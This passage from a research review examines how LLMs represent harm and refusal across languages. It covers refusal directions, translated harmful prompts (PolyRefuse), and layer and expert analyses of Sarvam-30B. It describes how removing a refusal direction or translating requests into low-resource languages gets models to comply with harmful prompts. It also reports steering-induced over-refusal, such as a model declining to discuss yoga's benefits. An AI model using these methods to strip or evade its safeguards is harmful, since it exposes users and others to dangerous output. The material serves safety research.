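Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the common space is English-centred. They had four models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of the words written by Gemma-2-27B, 69% by Mixtral-8x22B, 55% by Llama-3.1-70B and 41% by Aya-23-35B. Of the four, Aya was trained on the widest range of languages and Gemma on the narrowest. English equivalents appeared far more often for nouns and verbs than for words such as "the" or "of".

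As the flower example showed, the lens can display English for a language-neutral concept, so Schut and colleagues' steering experiment is more important. They built directions for 72 topics from sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, then added them while the model wrote in each language. English directions worked best, even compared with directions built from the language the model was writing in. They reason that in a neutral space, directions from every language should work about equally well.

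Wu and colleagues conclude, more mildly, that every model has a shared space, or semantic hub, which its dominant language merely anchors. When Llama-3 read Chinese text, the lens gave the English version of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese one from layer 17 to layer 31. Baichuan-2's middle layers favoured Chinese even when the text was English. BLOOM's middle layers did not clearly favour either language, yet the model still represented translations more similarly than unrelated sentences. A model evidently doesn't need a dominant language to have a shared space. Wu and colleagues also made Llama-3's Spanish and Chinese text more positive or negative by steering with the difference between the activations for "Good" and "Bad". The English words worked about as well as the Spanish or Chinese ones.

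The two steering results conflict less than they appear to. An English direction could work best because the model has seen far more English and represents English words with less error, just as averaging may have reduced error in Dumas and colleagues' experiment. Schut and colleagues found that directions for the same topic are fairly similar across languages but partly language-specific. When they blended the activations for a question about a capital city in two languages, the language of the answer shifted but accuracy stayed about the same. Both findings are consistent with activations that combine a shared concept with a language-specific part. Researchers still disagree about how much the shared part resembles English, and the comparison of Gemma with Aya and of Llama-3 with Baichuan-2 suggests that the resemblance depends on the training data.

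How well refusal transfers between languages should depend on whether the shared space is neutral or English-centred. If it is neutral, a harm direction learned from Spanish requests should work as well in English as one learned from English requests works in Spanish, provided the model knows both languages well. If it is English-centred, safety training on English examples should protect other languages better than training on those languages protects English. The model should also be more likely to miss a harmful request that depends on a local idiom with no ready English equivalent. By the same reasoning, Chinese would be the best language for safety training in a mainly Chinese model.

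In the RefusEU runs, English training protected Latvian far better than Latvian training protected English. This fits the English-centred view, but the Latvian examples were weaker, which could also explain the difference. An English-centred space would be a problem for speakers of languages that the model maps onto it poorly, but not for a developer who trains mainly in English.

### From single words to whole requests

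Most of these experiments use very simple material. Wendler and colleagues used single-token words, and Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple concepts and none specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Whether a request is harmful depends on the purpose of the whole sentence. "How do I treat someone who has been poisoned?" and "How do I poison someone?" share most of their concepts, so a model could map every word correctly in both languages and still fail to tell the harmful request from the harmless one.

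Some models represent who does what to whom, as well as what a sentence is about. Wu and colleagues tested this in English by pairing sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal description of who sold what to whom, and with the same description with the two names swapped. This test is stricter than comparing translations with unrelated sentences, which a model could pass by representing only the topic. Both descriptions used the same words, but the models' activations for the sentence were closer to those for the correct description. The exception was BLOOM, which did little better than chance.

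Wu and colleagues did not run this check between two human languages. A version for refusal could compare the activation for a Swahili request for a way to poison someone with the activations for two English requests, one for a way to poison someone and one for a way to treat poisoning. If the Swahili activation is consistently closer to that of the English request with the same purpose, the shared representation includes purpose. If it is about equally close to both, a classifier trained to detect harm in English would have little basis for detecting it in Swahili.

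Several of the experiments included models of 70 billion parameters and found the same patterns, so model size is less of a concern. The evidence is weaker for languages with little training text. EuroLLM's training data contained no Swahili, Welsh or Cantonese, and Körner and colleagues found that it largely failed to translate even single words into or out of Swahili and Welsh. It handled Cantonese fairly well, probably because Cantonese resembles Mandarin. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* also reports that the models that each learned one language aligned better with one another as their training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes.

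*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) compares 30 languages, including Yoruba, Zulu and Twi, in nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. It measures cosine similarity and how evenly activations spread across directions. It reports "geometric deficiencies" in low-resource languages and tests extra training terms to correct them. If a language's activations crowd into a few directions, harmful and harmless requests in that language may be hard to tell apart even when the model understands them.

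*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, comparing the activation at the end of the reasoning in each language with the activation for the same problem in English. Telugu was less similar to English than high-resource languages were. So was Japanese, which has much more text than Telugu but uses a different script from English. Activations in Swahili were relatively closer to those in other languages than to those in English. The paper cautions that two languages can also look similar simply because the model reached the same correct answer in both.

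Even the middle layers may retain more language-specific information than the three-phase picture suggests. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) started from the usual expectation that languages separate in the first and last layers and overlap in between, and examined text that could be either Portuguese or Spanish. According to its full title, language-specific features are represented "Everywhere". Refusal could still transfer across languages if the language-specific part of the representation is perpendicular to the direction the model uses to detect harm.

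## Whether refusal has the same direction in every language

A model that shares concept representations across languages could still use one direction to turn them into a decision to refuse in English and another in Thai. Researchers test this by estimating a refusal direction in each language and checking whether a direction from one language controls refusal in the others.

### Estimating the direction

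The standard method comes from English. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the activations at the tokens that the chat format places between the user's request and the reply. For each layer and each of these token positions, they computed

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests).

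A model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidate vectors. A difference between averages reflects any difference between the two sets of requests, including topic and style, so many candidates may have little to do with refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested every candidate on another 32 requests of each kind. They kept the one that was best at suppressing refusal when removed and inducing it when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

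Removal uses only the direction of r, but Arditi and colleagues added r at its full length, which is the distance between the two averages.

Researchers tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Normally these models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the refusal direction made them refuse far fewer and often produce unsafe text. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

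Removing a direction tests whether it causes refusal. Wang and colleagues did this on Llama-3.1-8B in English, and also removed two other candidate vectors as a control. Removing the selected direction cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.5% to 68.0%. Removing the other two vectors left refusal at 100% and 55%, so the effect depends on which direction is removed.

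### One direction or several

Later work casts doubt on the idea that refusal has a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found cones of them, each containing every combination of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights. They also found directions for which interventions on one do not affect the others. This is a stricter condition than being perpendicular, because later layers can turn a change along one direction into a change along another.

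In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, from declining to help with a crime to replying that a question is incomplete. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and for some pairs close to zero. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The refusals differed mainly in wording. For example, a direction estimated from requests that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it was not human when refusing.

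Removing directions distinguished the categories better. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the direction for any one category turned at most 14% of the model's refusals into answers, but removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81%. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues traced this to a small set of features shared by every category and many others specific to one or a few.

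If adding a German refusal direction makes a model refuse in Thai, that is weak evidence that the two languages share a direction, since quite different directions can also cause refusal. Removing the German direction and checking whether the model stops refusing in Thai is a stricter test. A cosine similarity of 0.5 between two languages' refusal directions need not mean that refusal works differently in them, because the directions for two kinds of refusal within English can differ that much.

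### Refusal in fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse by using Google Translate to translate Arditi and colleagues' English requests into German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. Each language has 572 harmful test prompts. They translated the models' replies back into English and had WildGuard, an open moderation model, judge whether each one refused. The table gives the compliance rate before any intervention, in percent, for six of the 14 languages.

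| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Yoruba differs from the other languages in all three models. Translation errors may explain a little of this. When Wang and colleagues translated the prompts back into English, the Yoruba ones scored 72 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 82 to 91 for the other languages they checked. But the errors could have arisen in the translation back into English, and a prompt that has lost some detail is usually still a harmful request.

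They call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful prompts in it. They apply the term loosely, since they include Korean and Japanese, where Llama complied with 29% and 25% of the harmful prompts. Yoruba is the only language they class as misaligned.

Removing the English refusal direction from models in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families sharply increased their compliance with prompts in every other safety-aligned language, whatever its script. Removing a direction estimated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had a similar effect on Llama, Qwen and Gemma, raising compliance to near or above 90% across the safety-aligned languages. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well.

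These results are strong evidence that the models rely on something these languages share when refusing in any of them. Wang and colleagues wanted to distinguish an English-centred mechanism, in which only the English direction transfers, from a universal one, in which any language's direction transfers, and the results favour the universal one. However, the test can't detect a modest English advantage like the one Schut and colleagues found when steering topics, because once a Thai direction has raised compliance to 90%, an English direction has little room to do better.

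Adding the English, German or Thai vector had the opposite effect, reducing compliance with harmful prompts to nearly zero in most languages. Compliance fell less in Yoruba. In Gemma, adding the English vector lowered Yoruba compliance from 58% to 28%, while compliance in most other languages fell to 0%.

Yoruba was also a poor source, since removing a direction estimated from Yoruba prompts had little effect on refusal in most other languages. It worked better in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that refusal is hard to induce or remove in a language without safety alignment. That is too strong for Gemma, because removing the English direction raised its Yoruba compliance from 57% to 87%. Much of Gemma's refusal in Yoruba therefore depends on the same direction as in English.

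### Parallel directions and poor separation

Wang and colleagues compared each language's refusal direction with the differences between harmful and harmless prompt activations in the other languages. Cosine similarity was high around the layer they took the direction from, which was near layer 12 in Llama. They conclude that refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages, and they attribute the failures to refuse outside English to the model separating harmful prompts poorly from harmless ones, which weakens the signal to refuse. In their plots, the harmful prompts that the model answered lie between the refused prompts and the harmless ones.

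To measure separation they used the silhouette score. For each activation, let a be its average distance to activations of the same kind, harmful or harmless, and b its average distance to those of the other kind. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

averaged over all activations. It is close to 1 for two tight groups that lie far apart and close to 0 for two that overlap.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
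|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

English has the highest separation score in every model, as the explanation predicts, and in Gemma the language with the lowest score also has the most compliance. But in Llama, Yoruba has a higher score than German (0.32 against 0.22), although the model complies with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Yoruba also has a higher score than German in Qwen. Across the five non-English languages in the table, Llama's compliance tends to rise with separation, which is the reverse of what poor separation should cause.

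Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful prompts that form a compact group without being well separated from the harmless ones. This is plausible, but it means that the silhouette score doesn't measure what determines refusal. The score is a ratio of distances within one language. If all the distances between a language's activations shrank to 40% of their former values, the score would stay the same, but a refusal threshold that the model learned mainly from English would not shrink with them.

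### A parallel but shorter difference

The retained component that Oppong and colleagues compute does register length. If d is the English harmful-minus-harmless difference and d′ the difference in another language, it equals

(cosine similarity of d and d′) × (length of d′ / length of d).

A language can therefore lose part of the English signal because its difference vector points in a different direction or because it is shorter.

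This toy example uses invented numbers. On average, harmful English prompts project to 10 on the refusal direction and harmless ones to 0, and the model refuses when a prompt's projection is at least 5. In each of four imaginary languages, P, Q, R and S, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is exactly parallel to the difference in English.

| Language | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Retained component | Result |
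|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 10 | 100% | refuses only harmful prompts |
| P | 0 | 4 | 40% | answers everything |
| Q | −6 | 4 | 100% | answers everything |
| R | 6 | 16 | 100% | refuses everything |
| S | 3 | 7 | 40% | refuses only harmful prompts |

In P, harmful prompts move in the right direction but fall short of the threshold. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) calls this kind of failure subthreshold activation.

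In Q, the harmful-minus-harmless difference is as long as in English, but every prompt sits 6 units lower because it is in Q, so the model fails to refuse harmful prompts, as in P. R has the opposite offset, so the model refuses harmless prompts along with harmful ones. In S, a moderate offset makes up for a short difference, and the model behaves correctly even though the retained component is the same as in P.

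More generally, let o be the average projection of a language's harmless prompts and ρ its retained component as a fraction. Harmful prompts then project to o + 10ρ, and the model treats both kinds correctly, on average, if

o < 5 ≤ o + 10ρ.

With no offset, ρ must be at least 0.5. At ρ = 0.4, the offset must be at least 1 and less than 5. The range of offsets that work is 10ρ wide, so it is narrow for a language that retains little of the difference.

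The offset is easy to overlook because it shifts the harmful and harmless averages equally. It therefore cancels out of their difference and doesn't affect any cosine similarity or retained component computed from that difference. Oppong and colleagues found that Swahili prompts in Llama had negative raw dot products with the English direction, even though the Swahili difference aligned with it fairly well. They advise analysing raw positions and centred differences separately.

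### What the interventions can detect

In the toy example, removing the direction sets every projection to 0, so the model answers every request in all five languages, whatever the retained component and offset. Wang and colleagues' removal experiments therefore show that the model uses the direction when it refuses in these languages. They don't show that equally harmful requests produce equally large projections in each language, so the invariance gap could be large even if the direction is universal.

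Adding the full English difference raises every projection by 10. In P, harmful prompts go from 4 to 14 and harmless ones from 0 to 10, so the model refuses both. Adding 2 would have worked better, giving 6 and 2. In Q, the full addition works perfectly, giving 14 and 4. The right amount depends on the language. Wang and colleagues tested addition only on harmful prompts, which can't reveal over-refusal. Joad and colleagues also tested harmless prompts, and at the strengths they report, refusal of those usually rose to over 90%.

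The model's partial response in Yoruba is harder to explain this way. Adding 10 brings any prompt that starts at −5 or above to or past the threshold, so the model would still refuse harmful prompts if a short difference were the only problem. Either many Yoruba prompts start much lower, or the model needs more than this one direction to refuse in Yoruba.

Poor transfer from Yoruba is roughly what a short difference vector would produce. Any estimate from a limited number of prompts contains random error. If that error is perpendicular to the true difference and has length 4, the estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true direction when the true difference has length 10, but only 0.71 when it has length 4. A researcher could therefore mistake a short difference along the shared direction for a direction specific to that language.

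### The same pattern in real models

Aziz and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' explanation by extending PolyRefuse to 23 languages. The average refusal rate for harmful prompts across three models fell from 87.9% in languages with the most web text to 43.9% in those with the least (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They estimated a single refusal direction from ten well-resourced languages combined and computed how far each prompt in the other languages projects onto it.

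The projections still separated harmful from harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance is 0.5, and most languages were above 0.85, including several in which the model seldom refused. AUC depends only on the order of the scores within a language, so P and Q in the toy example would also have a high AUC. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, and Qwen needed a larger addition along the direction before refusal peaked.

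This weakens the claim that poor separation generally explains the failures. It doesn't show how much of the problem comes from a shorter difference and how much from an offset, because either would lower the scores of harmful prompts. Aziz and colleagues also found that thresholds set on well-resourced languages often worked badly in other languages, and that using one or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language often improved them. Moving the threshold can correct for either problem.

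In some languages, models fail to refuse many harmful prompts and also refuse many harmless ones. In Yoruba, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones. A shorter difference alone, as in P, would lead to missed harmful prompts but not to so many refusals of harmless ones. An upward offset, widely scattered scores or misunderstanding could cause those refusals. In Amharic, the same model refused about 5% of each, so its refusals barely distinguish harmful from harmless requests in either language.

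Ifebi and colleagues found a similar gap between information and behaviour using probes trained separately in each language. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward, even where the models often complied with harmful requests. Because each language had its own probe, this shows that the activations contain information about harm, but not that the information lies along the English direction. Aziz and colleagues' result is stronger evidence for a shared direction, because they took their direction from other languages.

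The direction can also differ between languages. In Oppong and colleagues' best case, Swahili in Llama, the retained component is 27%, the product of a cosine similarity of 0.46 and a difference about 59% as long as the English one. The change in direction therefore reduces the component slightly more than the loss of length does. However, Oppong and colleagues measured at one fixed layer, whereas Wang and colleagues compared languages at the point in the model where the direction had the most effect on refusal, which should favour agreement.

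### Which prompts went into the estimate

Wang and colleagues also filtered the prompts before they estimated each direction. For every language they identified the words with which the model typically begins a refusal, such as "I" in English or "Ich" in German, and computed

refusal score = log P − log(1 − P),

where P is the total probability of those words at the start of the reply. The score is negative when P is below one half. They dropped every harmful prompt with a negative score, then sampled 128 of the rest.

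They did this to make sure that the activations had to do with refusal. But it selects prompts by the outcome under study, which can make the directions look longer and more parallel than they are for harmful requests in general. Suppose that harmful prompts in language P follow a bell curve around 4 with a standard deviation of 2. About 31% of them reach 5, and those average about 6.3. A researcher who kept only the refused prompts would report a retained component of 63% instead of 40%. If the difference also had a part of length 4 perpendicular to the English direction, filtering would raise its cosine similarity with English from 0.71 to 0.84.

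The distortion is small in languages where the model refuses nearly all prompts, such as English and German, and greatest in a language such as Yoruba, where Llama refused only 17% of the test prompts. The filter therefore does little to undermine the results of removing the English and German directions, which Wang and colleagues tested on all 572 harmful prompts in each language. It matters more for the claim that directions are parallel across languages. Estimating each direction twice, from all harmful prompts and from only the refused ones, would show how much of the agreement comes from the filter. But the procedure does not guarantee agreement. When Ivanova repeated it on Qwen2.5-14B with four lower-resource languages, only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one, while those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged.

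## Recognising harm and producing a refusal are separate steps

Wang and colleagues estimated a refusal direction by comparing harmful requests that the model tended to refuse with harmless ones that it would normally answer. That direction could reflect the harm in the requests, the model's tendency to refuse, or both. Separating the two requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

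### Harm at the end of the request, refusal just before the reply

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds of request in English for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. In one case, Llama-3 refused a harmless question about how to "strangle" options, which is a type of financial trade.

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two positions: the last token of the request, and the last of the tokens that the chat format places between request and reply. A model has read the whole request by either position, but when the researchers left out the format tokens, refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

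At each position and layer, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused (μ₁) and of harmless requests that it answered (μ₂). They then gave other requests the score

s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂),

which is positive if the activation h is more similar to the first average. At the last token of the request, harmful requests scored above zero on average even if the model went on to answer them, and harmless ones scored below zero even if it refused them. Activations there group by harm. At the last format token the pattern reversed, so activations there group by what the model is about to do. In Llama-2 this reversal appeared only in the later layers.

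The harm direction is the difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. The refusal direction is the difference between refused and answered requests, measured at the last format token. In Llama-2, their average cosine similarity is only about 0.1. Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harm direction caused refusals for up to 94% of them and the refusal direction for up to 100%, but the harm direction was much less effective in the other two models.

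Both directions can cause refusal, so Zhao and colleagues used a test in which the two directions would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also a refusing word. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harm direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

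Later studies support the distinction, with some complications. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements. In Llama-3.1-8B, an apparent effect of 23% disappeared in a repeat test that used a random direction of the same length as a control. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found that the harm and refusal directions were only weakly aligned in attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

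*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, a request's projection onto the harm direction depended on the request's last token. If the harmful requests in a dataset end in a full stop more often than the harmless ones, the "harm" direction partly encodes punctuation. This problem especially affects comparisons between languages, because Hindi and English end sentences with different marks. It affects the "Certainly" or "No" test less, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that encoded only punctuation would make the model call a harmless request harmful.

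### What the distinction means for translated requests

If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, a model could recognise a harmful request in every language but refuse in only some of them. Zhao and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in English, the only language they tested. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusal, lowered the refusal score while the harm score often stayed positive. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered both. The team also fine-tuned a model on up to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The model then complied with new harmful requests, but its harm scores for them hardly changed.

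Translating a harmful request could prevent a refusal either by hiding the harm from the model or by leaving it recognisable without triggering refusal. Aziz and colleagues argued for the second explanation because their harm scores separated harmful from harmless requests even where models seldom refused. However, they measured those scores at the last token of the prompt, where activations in the English experiments group by whether the model refuses. They may therefore have measured a refusal signal too weak to cause a refusal, rather than a separate recognition of harm.

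Ifebi and colleagues measured the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal just before the reply in 18 languages. Across languages, the two signals correlated at −0.79 in Aya, −0.68 in Llama and +0.53 in Qwen. If a stronger harm signal simply produced a stronger refusal signal, all three correlations should be positive. Eighteen languages are too few for precise estimates, but the negative correlations in Aya and Llama are hard to reconcile with a single signal that determines both harm recognition and refusal.

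### One model in English and five Indic languages

The most detailed study of this distinction across languages is *Decided Upstream, Written Late* by Kompella and Mahajan (2026). They examined Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indic languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which nearly every layer contains 128 small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. They used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

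The table follows three measurements through the model's 19 layers, which are numbered 0 to 18.

| Measurement | Early layer | Layer 11 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe that identifies the language (chance is 17%) | 99.6% (layer 1) | 40% | 96% |
| Length of the difference between refusing and complying | 2.2 (layer 4) | 13.7 | 81.7 |
| Overlap of harm-related experts between English and Indic languages | not given | 0.43 | 0.03 |

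At layer 11, where the language is hardest to identify, the harm directions of the Indic languages have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with English. But the harmful-minus-harmless difference has a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indic languages. Multiplying the cosine similarity with English by the ratio of Indic to English length gives a retained component of about 53% to 60%. That is about twice the 27% that Oppong and colleagues found in their best case, Swahili in Llama. Sarvam's developer built it for these languages, so this is probably close to the best that current training achieves.

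Kompella and Mahajan found that the model represents harm in the Indic languages along nearly the same direction as in English, but at little more than half the strength. A harm probe was also about seven percentage points more accurate in English. They conclude that the gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm, but these results suggest that the conclusion needs qualifying.

Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate harm probe for each language in Llama, Qwen and Aya, and found much less agreement between the probes' directions. Even for well-resourced languages, the direction was 40 to 65 degrees from the English one (cosine similarities of about 0.77 to 0.42). But different probes can separate the same two groups of activations, so a large angle between probes doesn't rule out a shared harm direction. The difference between the groups' averages is the more direct measure, though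 the 0.90 figure comes from one model and six languages.

### How the harm signal becomes a refusal

Kompella and Mahajan also compared the activations of replies that refused with those of replies that complied, at the point where the model gives its verdict. The difference is largest at the end of the model and is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at any layer. This fits the idea of two separate steps, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and these two come from different positions in the text. The harm signal may also still influence refusal in later layers.

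To test that influence, the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10. In a single pass through the model, this raised the log-probability of a refusing word by 1.70 at that layer, making it about five times as likely. The gain shrank to 0.62 by layer 14, and by the last layer the word was less likely than without the addition. When they added the direction again for every token the model generated, it refused 65% of the harmful Indic requests it had previously answered. Adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of those requests. With the harm direction added, the model also refused 4% of harmless requests.

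The 95% confidence interval for that 65% runs from 50% to 78%, which implies only a few dozen test requests. In a separate comparison, adding the direction at layer 8 restored refusal in 93% of failures, compared with 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The harm signal seems to affect the decision only if it arrives before the later layers.

Sarvam's written reasoning may explain why the repeated addition worked so much better, because it gives the intervention many tokens to act on before the model answers. A model that replies immediately might respond differently to the intervention. Even for Indic requests, 90% to 95% of the characters in the reasoning are basic Latin, and the researchers describe it as English. The model can apparently reason about a Hindi request in English and still comply, which complicates the idea that refusal fails because the model handles it separately in each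 language.

They traced the late change to two parts of the final layer. The experts raise the probability of refusal, while the attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, lowers it. Halving the attention component's output restored refusal in 54% of failures, and the model refused only 1 of 35 harmless requests. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 9%. Doubling the experts' output more than doubled perplexity and, in a test on only six prompts, produced degraded text instead of clean refusals.

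### Whether each language uses different experts

For each language and layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with whether a request was harmful. They measured the overlap between two languages by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on either. At layer 11, English shared five to seven of its ten experts with each Indic language, and the overlap averaged 0.43. At layer 18, it shared two at most, and the average was 0.03, no higher than chance. They suggest that this late divergence could cause the gap, because refusal could fail in one language without affecting the others.

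Noise could also explain the low overlap. If expert use at layer 18 hardly depends on harm in any language, each list of ten is mostly noise, and noisy lists rarely overlap. The researchers could check this by making two English lists from separate halves of the English prompts. If those lists overlap with each other but not with the Hindi list, the languages use different experts. If the two English lists also barely overlap, the low overlap between languages isn't evidence of a difference between them.

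The same rise and fall in overlap appeared in Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indic languages and 7% in English. It also had one late component that promoted refusal and another that opposed it. But the researchers ran the model without written reasoning, so these results don't test their claim that refusal builds up as the model generates text.

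### Features that mix safety with language

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the same separation. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. As in Brinkmann and colleagues' study of grammar, the autoencoders split each activation into a few features, each with its own direction.

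The researchers gave the models translated questions about possible misuses of technology and had three other language models vote on whether each reply was harmful. For every language and layer, they selected the five features that best predicted a harmful reply, the five that best predicted a harmless one and the five that best identified the language. The labels describe the reply and not the request, so the "harm" features are better evidence of what the model is going to do than of whether it recognises harm. It therefore makes sense that they predicted best in the late layers, in all eight languages for Qwen and Gemma and in most for Llama.

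Languages shared these features most in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, but in the late layers of Qwen, where Arabic and Russian shared about half of their combined harm features. In all three models, English shared the fewest late-layer safety features with other languages. This is surprising because English refusal directions transfer well. But each list has only five features, so two languages can share few of them and still use similar directions overall.

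To measure how far safety features also encode language, Upadhyaya and Sikdar took the cosine similarity between each harm feature and the most similar language feature, then averaged the results. In the late layers, the average was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but only about 0.1 in Gemma. When features overlap, editing one also affects the other. If a harm feature has a cosine similarity of 0.54 with a Hindi feature, removing one unit of the harm feature also removes 0.54 units along the Hindi feature's direction.

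The researchers tested this by switching off the five harm features while the models answered in Hindi.

| Model | Similarity of harm and Hindi features | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | Fully fluent replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 27.2% | 8.2% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 50.9% | 19.6% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.04 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 95% |

Llama and Qwen also wrote substantially less of their replies in Hindi, while Gemma kept replying in Hindi. The judges had instructions to count incoherent or repetitive answers as harmless, so some of the large drop in harmful replies from Llama and Qwen may come from damaged text rather than refusals.

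In a second experiment, the team switched off Vietnamese features associated with harmless replies and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. As a side effect, the share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, compared with 5 in Gemma and less than 1 in Llama. When asked in Vietnamese how to disguise the contents of a package, Qwen refused in Chinese.

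When the team instead chose features nearly perpendicular to the language features, Qwen kept answering in Vietnamese. Its rate of harmful replies fell from 19.6% to 17.2%, compared with 15.6% when it switched to Chinese. Developers may be able to avoid the language switch, but with a smaller gain in safety.

Gemma mixes safety with language the least and also refuses most consistently across languages in the tests by Wang and colleagues and by Aziz and colleagues. Keeping the two apart might help refusal carry over between languages, but a comparison of three models that differ in many other ways can't establish that. Upadhyaya and Sikdar did not test any language as poorly resourced as Yoruba, where the gap is largest.

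### Which step a defence has to repair

Suppose a model multiplies its reading of harm by the strength of the connection to refusal, and refuses when the result is at least 5. English and three imaginary languages might look like this:

| Language | Reading, harmful | Reading, harmless | Connection | Refuses at first | Refuses after adding 3 to every reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 0 | 1 | harmful only | harmful only |
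| J | 10 | 0 | 0.4 | nothing | harmful only |
| K | 4 | 0 | 1 | nothing | harmful only |
| L | 4 | 4 | 1 | nothing | everything |

In J, the connection between recognising harm and refusing is weak. In K, the reading of harm is weak, and in L, the reading doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones at all. Adding to the reading restores refusal in both J and K, so we can't tell from a successful repair which step was at fault. We can rule out L, because adding to the reading there would make the model refuse harmless requests too.

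Sarvam's Indic languages behave like J or K, since adding the harm direction restored most refusals with few false alarms. Their weaker harm signal suggests K, and the late differences between languages would suggest J if they are real. Both faults may be present. A harm reading of 5.5 (55% of the English reading) would still produce refusal with a full-strength connection, but not if the connection were also weakened to 0.8.

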